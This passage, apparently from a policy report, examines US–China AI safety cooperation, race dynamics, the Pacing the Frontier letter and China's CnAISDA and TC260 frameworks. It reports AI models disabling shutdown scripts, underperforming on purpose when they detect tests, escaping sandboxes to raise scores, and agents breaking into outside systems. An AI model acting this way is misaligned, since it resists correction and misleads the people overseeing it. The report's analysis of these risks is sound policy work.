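The calculation changes if the two companies' risks are not independent. Suppose both use the same training method, and a hidden flaw in it would cause a disaster at both or at neither. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5 per cent rather than 9.75 per cent. But if one company cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, and would now fail only when the other fails too, the total stays at 5 per cent. It falls to 1 per cent only if both repair the flaw. Shared flaws are quite plausible, since Chinese and American developers read the same papers and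 some Chinese models have been trained on the answers of American ones. If such flaws are common, one company acting alone reduces the total risk by even less than the first calculation suggests.

One company's precautions can also affect how the other behaves. If the first company cuts its chance of disaster to 1 per cent and slows down, the second may rush to take the lead. If that raises the second company's chance of disaster to 10 per cent, the total would be 10.9 per cent, slightly worse than before anyone took precautions. An accident, by contrast, can frighten other companies into taking more care.

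Which developer is least careful depends on the danger. Khalid pointed out that neither of the OpenAI episodes involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. For agents that escape, the weak point in 2026 seems to have been the American companies with the most capable systems. For misuse by criminals, Remler's figures on refusals suggest it is Chinese open-weight models. A careless company with a weak model matters less than either. In other cases, the most capable developer matters most. If one company finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer, however careless the other companies are.

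### Whether rivalry reduces caution

American officials openly cite rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

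Competition has not stopped every precaution. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, Fortune (2026) reported. The US government has also restricted its own companies, using export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and getting OpenAI to limit the release of another model, while Chinese open-weight models faced no such restrictions. The strict version of the premise, that no competitor can risk stopping for anything, is therefore false. A weaker version, that competition allows a short stop after an embarrassing accident but not a long one as a precaution, still seems credible. The companies largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

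Axios called the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both held back. Promises alone cannot solve it, because each player would gain by breaking them. Bessent's remark, taken literally, describes an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Trustworthy information about the other side may be enough to solve that game. The Center for American Progress saw that the remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change Washington's calculation or that it might change nothing. After the September summit, Trump said he still meant to outpace China, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better.

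American companies also race one another, as do Chinese ones. An agreement between the two governments would not remove that competitive pressure unless each also restrained its own companies.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such pressure might operate when *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Taking more precautions therefore reduces the risk of disaster if a team wins, but also makes that team less likely to win.

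Dropping all precautions improves a team's score by at most 1, so how much recklessness helps depends on the maximum µ. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, and skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a weak team can beat a strong one by being reckless.

A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

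Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would already win one race in *n*, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is more than 1, the equilibrium is complete safety. Safety rises with µ and falls with enmity and the number of teams.

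The result about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety at a given level of enmity, *e*, depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to complete safety, because this is the most caution it can take without giving the second team a reason to gamble. If the lead is small, the leader takes few precautions. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous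 than private or public knowledge of them, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

The formula for the leader's safety level gives some support to Anthropic's argument that a long lead allows caution, and equal support to reducing enmity between rivals. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise this to 0.6. Chip controls may both lengthen the lead and increase the enmity, in which case the two effects partly cancel out. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects.

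Several of the model's assumptions fit the United States and China badly. The least realistic is that the race has one winner and only the winner's safety matters, which contradicts the second premise of the shared-problem argument. In 2026 a dozen or so companies had powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies though no one had won the race. The model also draws all teams' capabilities from the same range, whereas American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot learn from a small accident or punish a reckless rival. Finally, the model assumes that safety always slows teams by the same amount, which rules out a shared method that would reduce the delay.

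The result about information is also easy to misapply. It concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against exchanging incident reports or techniques for monitoring models. It may be an argument against joint tests of dangerous abilities, which would show each side how far the other had progressed. But the safest case in the table is no longer possible, because companies publish benchmark scores and anyone can download the best Chinese models.

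### What rivals can share

If a laboratory in Beijing adopts a monitoring technique from one in California, the Californians can still use it. Knowledge differs in this way from chips or researchers' time, and the fourth premise is true almost by definition. People dispute whether sharing has other drawbacks. The main worry is that sharing safety research also spreads capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. RLHF is an alignment method, but it also makes models perform better, so a country that shares such a method may strengthen its rival.

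Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues replied in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the danger of cooperating depends on the kind of research. They considered the risks that cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assessed four areas of research against these risks and judged two less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than the others.

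| Area | What it involves | Why rivals could cooperate | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Confirming a claim rarely improves a model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance | Less challenging |
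| Protocols and best practices | Written procedures, such as safety frameworks and a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | States may bend standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing clusters and software for research | It makes results easier to compare and pools costs | The same equipment can serve to build dangerous systems | More challenging |
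| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can be reused to improve it, and tests on weapons or hacking may reveal secrets | More challenging |

The areas are broad and have exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues thought a general testing tool such as Britain's Inspect carried little risk, although it counts as infrastructure. Tests for false or biased content are also much less sensitive than tests for cyberattack skills. An evaluator's trick can be as simple as asking a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products.

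Bucknall and colleagues took the Open Skies Treaty as their precedent for verification. It let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. They were less comfortable with protocols. World trade rules favour international standards over national ones, and Chinese companies had used this preference to impose standards on foreign firms after largely pushing those standards through a UN agency themselves. Bucknall and colleagues regarded such abuse as the exception.

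The paper ranks kinds of cooperation by risk and leaves their benefits for later work. The least risky cooperation may also prevent the fewest disasters, so the ranking alone is not enough to decide where to cooperate. Tests for biological and cyber dangers are probably the most useful thing the two countries could develop together, but they are also among the most sensitive. Verification research may be comparatively safe, but most of the methods are immature.

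The Center for American Progress went further than Bucknall and colleagues, calling on both governments to declare the latest research on alignment and control a public good and publish it. It argued that such techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. RLHF suggests that this is too simple, because what makes models behave well is also part of what companies sell. The think tank's stronger argument was that publishing might benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere. But those developers would still have to adopt the methods, and Remler's evidence suggests that some do so only under public pressure.

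### Relative gains and promises that nobody can check

A government may reject an arrangement that would make its own people safer if its rival would gain more. This concern for relative gains makes a slowdown especially hard to agree on, because slowing equally would keep the trailing country behind, and the leader would lose its lead if it slowed alone. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also confirm what many Chinese analysts already believe about American motives.

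The objection about relative gains is weaker against small arrangements. A warning that an AI agent has escaped gives the country that receives it no lasting advantage. Relative gains also matter less when a disaster would ruin both countries, but this persuades only people who think such a disaster is reasonably likely. An official who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand, and the chance of falling behind at one in two, will worry more about falling behind. Much of the disagreement about cooperation is probably due to different estimates of these risks, not different views about China.

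McGuire objected that China has little willingness to make firm commitments on AI safety or to keep them. One answer is to start with arrangements that do not depend on trust. Published research is useful to its readers whatever the other government does, and investigators may discover that an incident report is false when they examine the damaged systems. A limit on training is much harder to arrange without trust, because a country could gain much by cheating. Bucknall and colleagues noted that methods for verifying the use of computing power are still at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering, perhaps with spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

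The two sides also disagree about whose companies should accept outside scrutiny first. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a commentary that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. One was that Washington must first prove, through third-party audits of firms such as Anthropic, that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress replied that much of this was already coming, since a law in Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 and several states were investigating OpenAI. But the US government keeps the details of its framework for testing models secret, which makes it hard to show Beijing that the rules have any force. Cai's objection to "intrusive audits" suggests a similar reluctance on the Chinese side.

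Even governments willing to cooperate on AI safety need people who can carry out verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that doubts about intent, access and verification could undermine any talks between the two countries on AI safety.

### Whether the two sides fear the same things

It is also possible that "AI safety" means such different things in Beijing and Washington that there is no shared problem to solve. SCSP argued that Americans debate safety versus speed, whereas the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. Its best evidence was a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video to wage "public-opinion warfare". He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control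 of data and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

The Center for American Progress noted that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had found many different definitions of "loss of control" within China too. Two delegations could therefore agree to prevent loss of control but mean different things by it.

Still, the two governments can both want to prevent a danger even if they rank it differently or fear it for different reasons. If a rogue AI system shut down power stations across China, it would alarm a safety researcher because people had lost control of it, and a Party official because the chaos might threaten the Party's rule. Both would want to prevent it. There is also some agreement among experts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a joint proposal for managing frontier risks worldwide, led by Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,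 a Cambridge researcher.

The overlap is narrower than joint statements suggest. In August Bessent wanted guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". For an American official that probably means terrorists and criminal hackers, but the Chinese security services might also count dissidents. The other condition in CCTV's commentary addressed a similar problem from the Chinese side, by requiring that "a genuine security threat" be distinguished from mere technological competition. A short list of specific events, such as an agent breaking into other companies' systems, would meet that condition better than a general definition.

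### Proposals to pace the frontier

The most ambitious proposal based on the shared-problem argument is that countries jointly control how fast frontier AI advances. It gained prominence on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed. Fortune reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

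The signers worried that automating AI research could speed up development until people no longer understand or control the results. They also made a claim close to the third premise, that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

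The signers did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, and they did not specify what the tools would be. The tools would presumably have to measure how fast AI is automating research and verify that a company has slowed down, which raises the problem of verification again. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, added that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

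The Center for American Progress turned the idea into an agenda for the September talks. It proposed an emergency line for urgent warnings, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of alignment research and a joint presidential statement. The summit produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue, but no slowdown. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

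Most Chinese responses were to Amodei rather than to the letter. In an essay published on 12 September, he argued that the industry must slow itself down. He also urged Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). A slowdown on those terms would hold China back further while the Americans set their own pace. Two days after the essay was published, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Experts quoted by the Global Times said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

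It is hard to tell how Chinese experts would have received the letter without the essay. Before the essay came out, CCTV's commentary had suggested joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which is similar to what the letter's signers wanted. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

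Later responses suggest that the objection goes beyond the chip controls. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy and should not hold back the technology "simply because of one concern or another". Gao also co-wrote the 2021 warning about self-improving AI, so at least one prominent Chinese scientist has taken loss of control seriously and still rejects slowing down as the remedy.

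## Chinese safety bodies and the rules they help write

The position in China's official documents on advanced AI is close to Gao Wen's. The documents now cover models that deceive their testers or escape human control, subjects that only a small group of Chinese scientists raised in the late 2010s. Two bodies did much to bring these subjects into official documents. CnAISDA gives the scientists a platform abroad, and TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes guidance for Chinese regulators and companies. Most of the guidance on advanced AI is voluntary, so it is better evidence of what officials worry about than of what companies have to do.

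### CnAISDA

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote the first comprehensive study of CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They singled out four people who helped build CnAISDA, all of whom already had connections in government.

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in the field. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan runs a Tsinghua institute on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads CISS, the centre where Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits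 on a national committee on AI governance and directs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing.

The first AI safety institutes, set up by Britain and the United States, gave this group a model. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of a Chinese counterpart. Rival candidates soon appeared. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. With a network of existing organisations, the government did not have to choose among the candidates. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

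The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank. Several of these already tested models for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had little to do with AI safety, among the members. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent economic development in a group whose other members are concerned with risk.

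CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding document proposed a system in which the United Nations would be the central forum and safety institutes would exchange methods and discuss common risks. It also said the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The English version asks for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to people. The Chinese version asks only for early warning (进行预警) and does not mention thresholds. The English version is more demanding, because a threshold would require someone to decide in advance how much danger is too much.

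Around the same time, Fu defended open models in the *South China Morning Post*. She granted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find faults, and disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Her view is hard to reconcile with the founding document, because nobody can curb the spread of a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. The two positions are compatible only if someone tests each model before release and can block it, and CnAISDA has no visible power to do either.

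CnAISDA also has no headquarters of its own, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In June 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but did not say which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body. Foreign partners therefore cannot tell whether any ministry would act on an agreement with CnAISDA.

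The body's name differs for English and Chinese readers. The English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the Chinese order. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network" (网络), which the usual English name replaces with "association", perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which China does not belong.

Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter more for the standing it gave its members than for its own work. Later events fit that prediction. In March 2026, TC260 put the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory in charge of its new working group on AI safety, with a CAICT official as one of the deputies. Two Tsinghua institutes, Xue's and Fu's, helped host a workshop on AI crises alongside that year's Munich Security Conference under their own names. CnAISDA may also have lost some of its purpose as China's representative.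 TC260's latest framework names WAICO, the organisation China launched in July 2026, as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. WAICO also has clearer backing from governments than CnAISDA does.

CnAISDA could not easily recover that purpose by taking on domestic work, because its members already test models and write standards, and have the staff and budgets to do so. It could usefully compare their results or settle disagreements between them, but it would first need to be given the authority.

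### The first two versions of TC260's framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. Each version has an official English translation, but Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks are mainly for domestic use. TC260 releases them during a Chinese cybersecurity week, which fits that view.

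TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which had set out China's aims for international AI policy a year earlier. The framework divided the dangers into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. It already covered the risk that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons and the risk that people could lose control of an advanced system, the two catastrophes that worry Western safety researchers most. But it contained little on open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer called the next version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models.

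Version 2.0, from September 2025, went further on all three subjects. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that this version added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. It recommends that developers build in control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, meaning automatic cut-offs and a switch that stops the system. These would work on a system that makes mistakes, but less well on one that had learned to interfere with the switch, a possibility that TC260 took up a year later.

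Version 2.0 warned that people could lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that terrorists might obtain it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive material out of training data. This addresses only part of the problem, because a model can look up documents that were not in its training data. A developer would also have to restrict what the model can retrieve, or train it to refuse.

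Other official documents were narrower. China's white paper on arms control, also from late 2025, flagged the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses but did not cover biological misuse or cyberattacks, as Concordia AI noted.

Version 2.0 described how a flaw in an open model can spread to everything others build from it, and warned of criminals who train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread. Such assessment would help a company choose which model to build on but would not stop criminals from training malicious versions.

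Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explanation of Version 2.0 for Chinese readers and counted its treatment of extreme risks among the most important changes. Hong was referring to both weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. However, Version 2.0 covers almost thirty risks and does not make clear which ones the leadership cares about most.

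### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters came from research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the regulator (the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology).

In the preface, TC260 writes that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, which could speed up AI development, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Gao and his coauthors described the same danger in 2021. TC260 asks for vigilance, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to control the pace of AI development.

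The section on how models depart from their developers' expectations is more specific. A model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports:

- A model that received an instruction to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
- A model that recognised a test did deliberately worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a better assessment.
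- A model broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to raise its test score.

TC260 does not name any company, but the third example matches what OpenAI disclosed in July. The behaviour in these examples makes some of the measures in version 2.0 less effective, because a model can disable its off switch or act differently when it notices a safety test. TC260 draws nearly the same conclusion, that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and evaluations of them harder to trust.

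Most of the new material in Version 3.0 concerns agents. An appendix, nine pages long in the Chinese text, covers how to manage their risks, and the main text lists ways they can go wrong, such as holding more permissions than they need or acting on a memory that someone has tampered with. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack a computer system to complete it. An agent that has too much access and pursues its goal too literally can cause this kind of loss of control without being self-aware.

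The passage on open models is more balanced than the debate abroad usually is, because TC260 criticises both open and closed models. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly check them, and users cannot adjust them. An open model's safeguards can be removed or bypassed, and no single repair reaches every copy. This criticism of open models goes beyond version 2.0's warning about flaws that spread, because it also covers models that were sound when released but cannot be recalled. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework also calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem (interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)).

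Some of the text concerns trade more than accidents. Among the risks to computing infrastructure, TC260 lists "certain countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A chip shortage is a problem for Chinese companies, but it does not make a model more likely to hurt anyone. The document covers it only because *anquan* includes the security of supply. The governing principles also combine two aims. They make innovation and development the "first priority" and include a call for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks.

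### The five risk levels

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contained only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the setting in which the system is used, how intelligent it is and the scale of its use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards project in China. TC260 left each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme.

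To take an invented example, a simple chatbot that answers visitors' questions in one museum would score low on all three factors. A more capable model that balances a city's electricity network would get a higher grade because of its setting, intelligence and scale. The electricity company would then have reason to take stronger precautions, such as requiring an engineer to approve each major change.

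The scheme suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It works less well for weapons, because one competent terrorist with a private copy of a model could do enormous damage. Assessors might catch such cases when they grade a model's level of intelligence, but only if they count dangerous knowledge as part of it. Open-weight models are also hard to grade by setting and scale, because their developers do not know who will run them or for what purpose.

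TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard ten days after it published version 2.0. Grading was still on its list of priorities in April 2026. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors, so the approach seems settled, though the details could still change.

### What companies have to obey

None of the three frameworks is binding. Wen said version 3.0 was not mandatory but served as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise products. The table compares version 3.0 with some other Chinese texts on AI.

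| Text | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) | Binding | Mostly control of content, including labels on synthetic media and checks for politically sensitive output |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Law, but with no new duties for AI developers | General support for both development and safety |
| TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies (2025) | Practice guidance | How to classify, grade and respond to security incidents |
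| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | Not binding | The whole range of risks, from false answers to loss of control |

AI Safety in China regarded the clause in the Cybersecurity Law as mainly a political signal, showing a preference for adding AI to existing laws over passing a separate AI law. The CAC has shown similar restraint. After its rules on generative AI, it did not hurry to issue more binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

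Voluntary guidance can quickly become binding in China. Sheehan and Singer compared the framework with the risk management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expected the Chinese document to be turned into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force.

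However, TC260 chose to finish labelling first. Labelling serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling information, and it is much easier to specify than protection against a deceptive model. AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, also dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks. The parts of the framework about loss of control have therefore moved more slowly towards becoming binding than the parts about content.

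China still lacks a dependable way to check compliance. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks (quoted in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on 央广网, China National Radio's website). Such a system could lead companies to take voluntary guidance seriously. Third parties would especially need to test for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safeguards. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that China still lacked regular professional tests for any of these.

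A national AI law could also make some of these duties binding. Two groups of legal scholars have drafted proposals, and in early 2026 both gave more attention to extreme risks. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes that might follow from loss of control or cascading failures. Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, proposed a permanent centre to assess open models. It would sort them into three tiers by capability and how widely they could spread, with the strictest treatment for those that would be seriously dangerous if misused. This comes closer than the published parts of TC260's grading scheme to dealing with the risk of a lone terrorist using a private copy of a model. But according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear whether or when a general AI law would pass.

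### The working group under Zhou Bowen

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. On 20 March 2026, it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, a scientist who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three of the four vice-chairs come from security institutions: the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information technology security. The fourth comes from CAICT.

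At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also suggested that countries explore ways to recognise one another's evaluation results. This would be compatible with Cai Cuihong's objection to treating one country's results as an international standard, provided the recognition was mutual. Each side would still have to learn a good deal about how the other tests its models.

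TC260's list of priorities, published a few days later, was more modest. It covered risk grading, assessments of how mature an organisation's AI security is, services that imitate human companions, agents, safeguards, and the protection of data and personal information. No item was specifically about loss of control, deception or weapons, though work on agents and safeguards may well help to prevent loss of control. AI Safety in China suggested watching for a revised plan of future standards, since the current one dates from January 2025 and implements only version 1.0 of the framework. If the revised plan includes standards on loss of control, deception and weapons, Zhou's remarks will have had some effect.

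TC260's second plenary meeting of 2026, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, drew more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260 has also published a 90-page study of autonomous agents, which identifies 11 threats. Most are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. But the study also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reads these measures as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. If so, standards for ordinary business software may be the easiest way to introduce protection against more extreme dangers.

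### How officials rank the danger

On 10 September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as frontier risks. Version 3.0 of the framework followed four days later. A regulator's warnings carry more weight than a professor's because a regulator can write rules, but the warnings do not show that it intends to.

Less than a year earlier, in late 2025, the state-affiliated think tank CAICT had taken a calmer view. It published a report that accepted loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a real risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI). CAICT works under the industry ministry, whose main interest is the industry's growth, so one might suspect that the ranking suited the ministry. But the opinion is also respectable, and many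 Western experts would have agreed with it.

The ranking is weak in using near-term likelihood to decide what to work on now. If protection against a danger takes five years to develop, the chance of that danger arriving in six or seven years matters a great deal, even if the chance for next year is close to zero. The ranking also predates OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. The escaped agents were not artificial general intelligence, and people did not permanently lose control of them, but someone ranking the risks again today would have reason to put at least this milder form of the danger higher.

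In February 2026 CAICT added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the framework for its safety tests. One of its 2025 reports had already listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. The report's four authors had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT's researchers also follow foreign work closely. ChinAI observed that the report drew on a German centre's research into jailbreaks and on Stanford University's AI Index. Officials who never attend a scientific dialogue with foreigners may therefore encounter the same ideas in a colleague's report.

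### From experts' words to official ones

Two phrases in version 3.0 show that experts and leaders take up each other's ideas. One of the framework's principles is to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). A similar demand appeared in 2021 in the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethical norms for AI, published by an advisory body that Xue Lan chaired. Experts had thus put the idea in an official but non-binding document five years before Xi used it at the World AI Conference and TC260 made it part of a principle.

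The same principle in version 3.0 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Most of this wording came from China's top leaders. In April 2025, the official summary of a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi repeated the list with small changes in July 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later, TC260's drafters adopted Xi's version almost word for word, including the reference to laws and regulations.

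Experts may still have helped shape what the leaders said. The Politburo session took place two months after CnAISDA proposed early warnings of catastrophic systems, and Singer and colleagues thought the group might be influencing the leadership. The timing fits that view, but "risk warning" and "emergency response" are also standard terms in Chinese policy on floods and epidemics, so officials could have applied them to AI without anyone's advice. It is safer to conclude that a leader's endorsement of a worry gives people who write standards permission and a reason to elaborate it.

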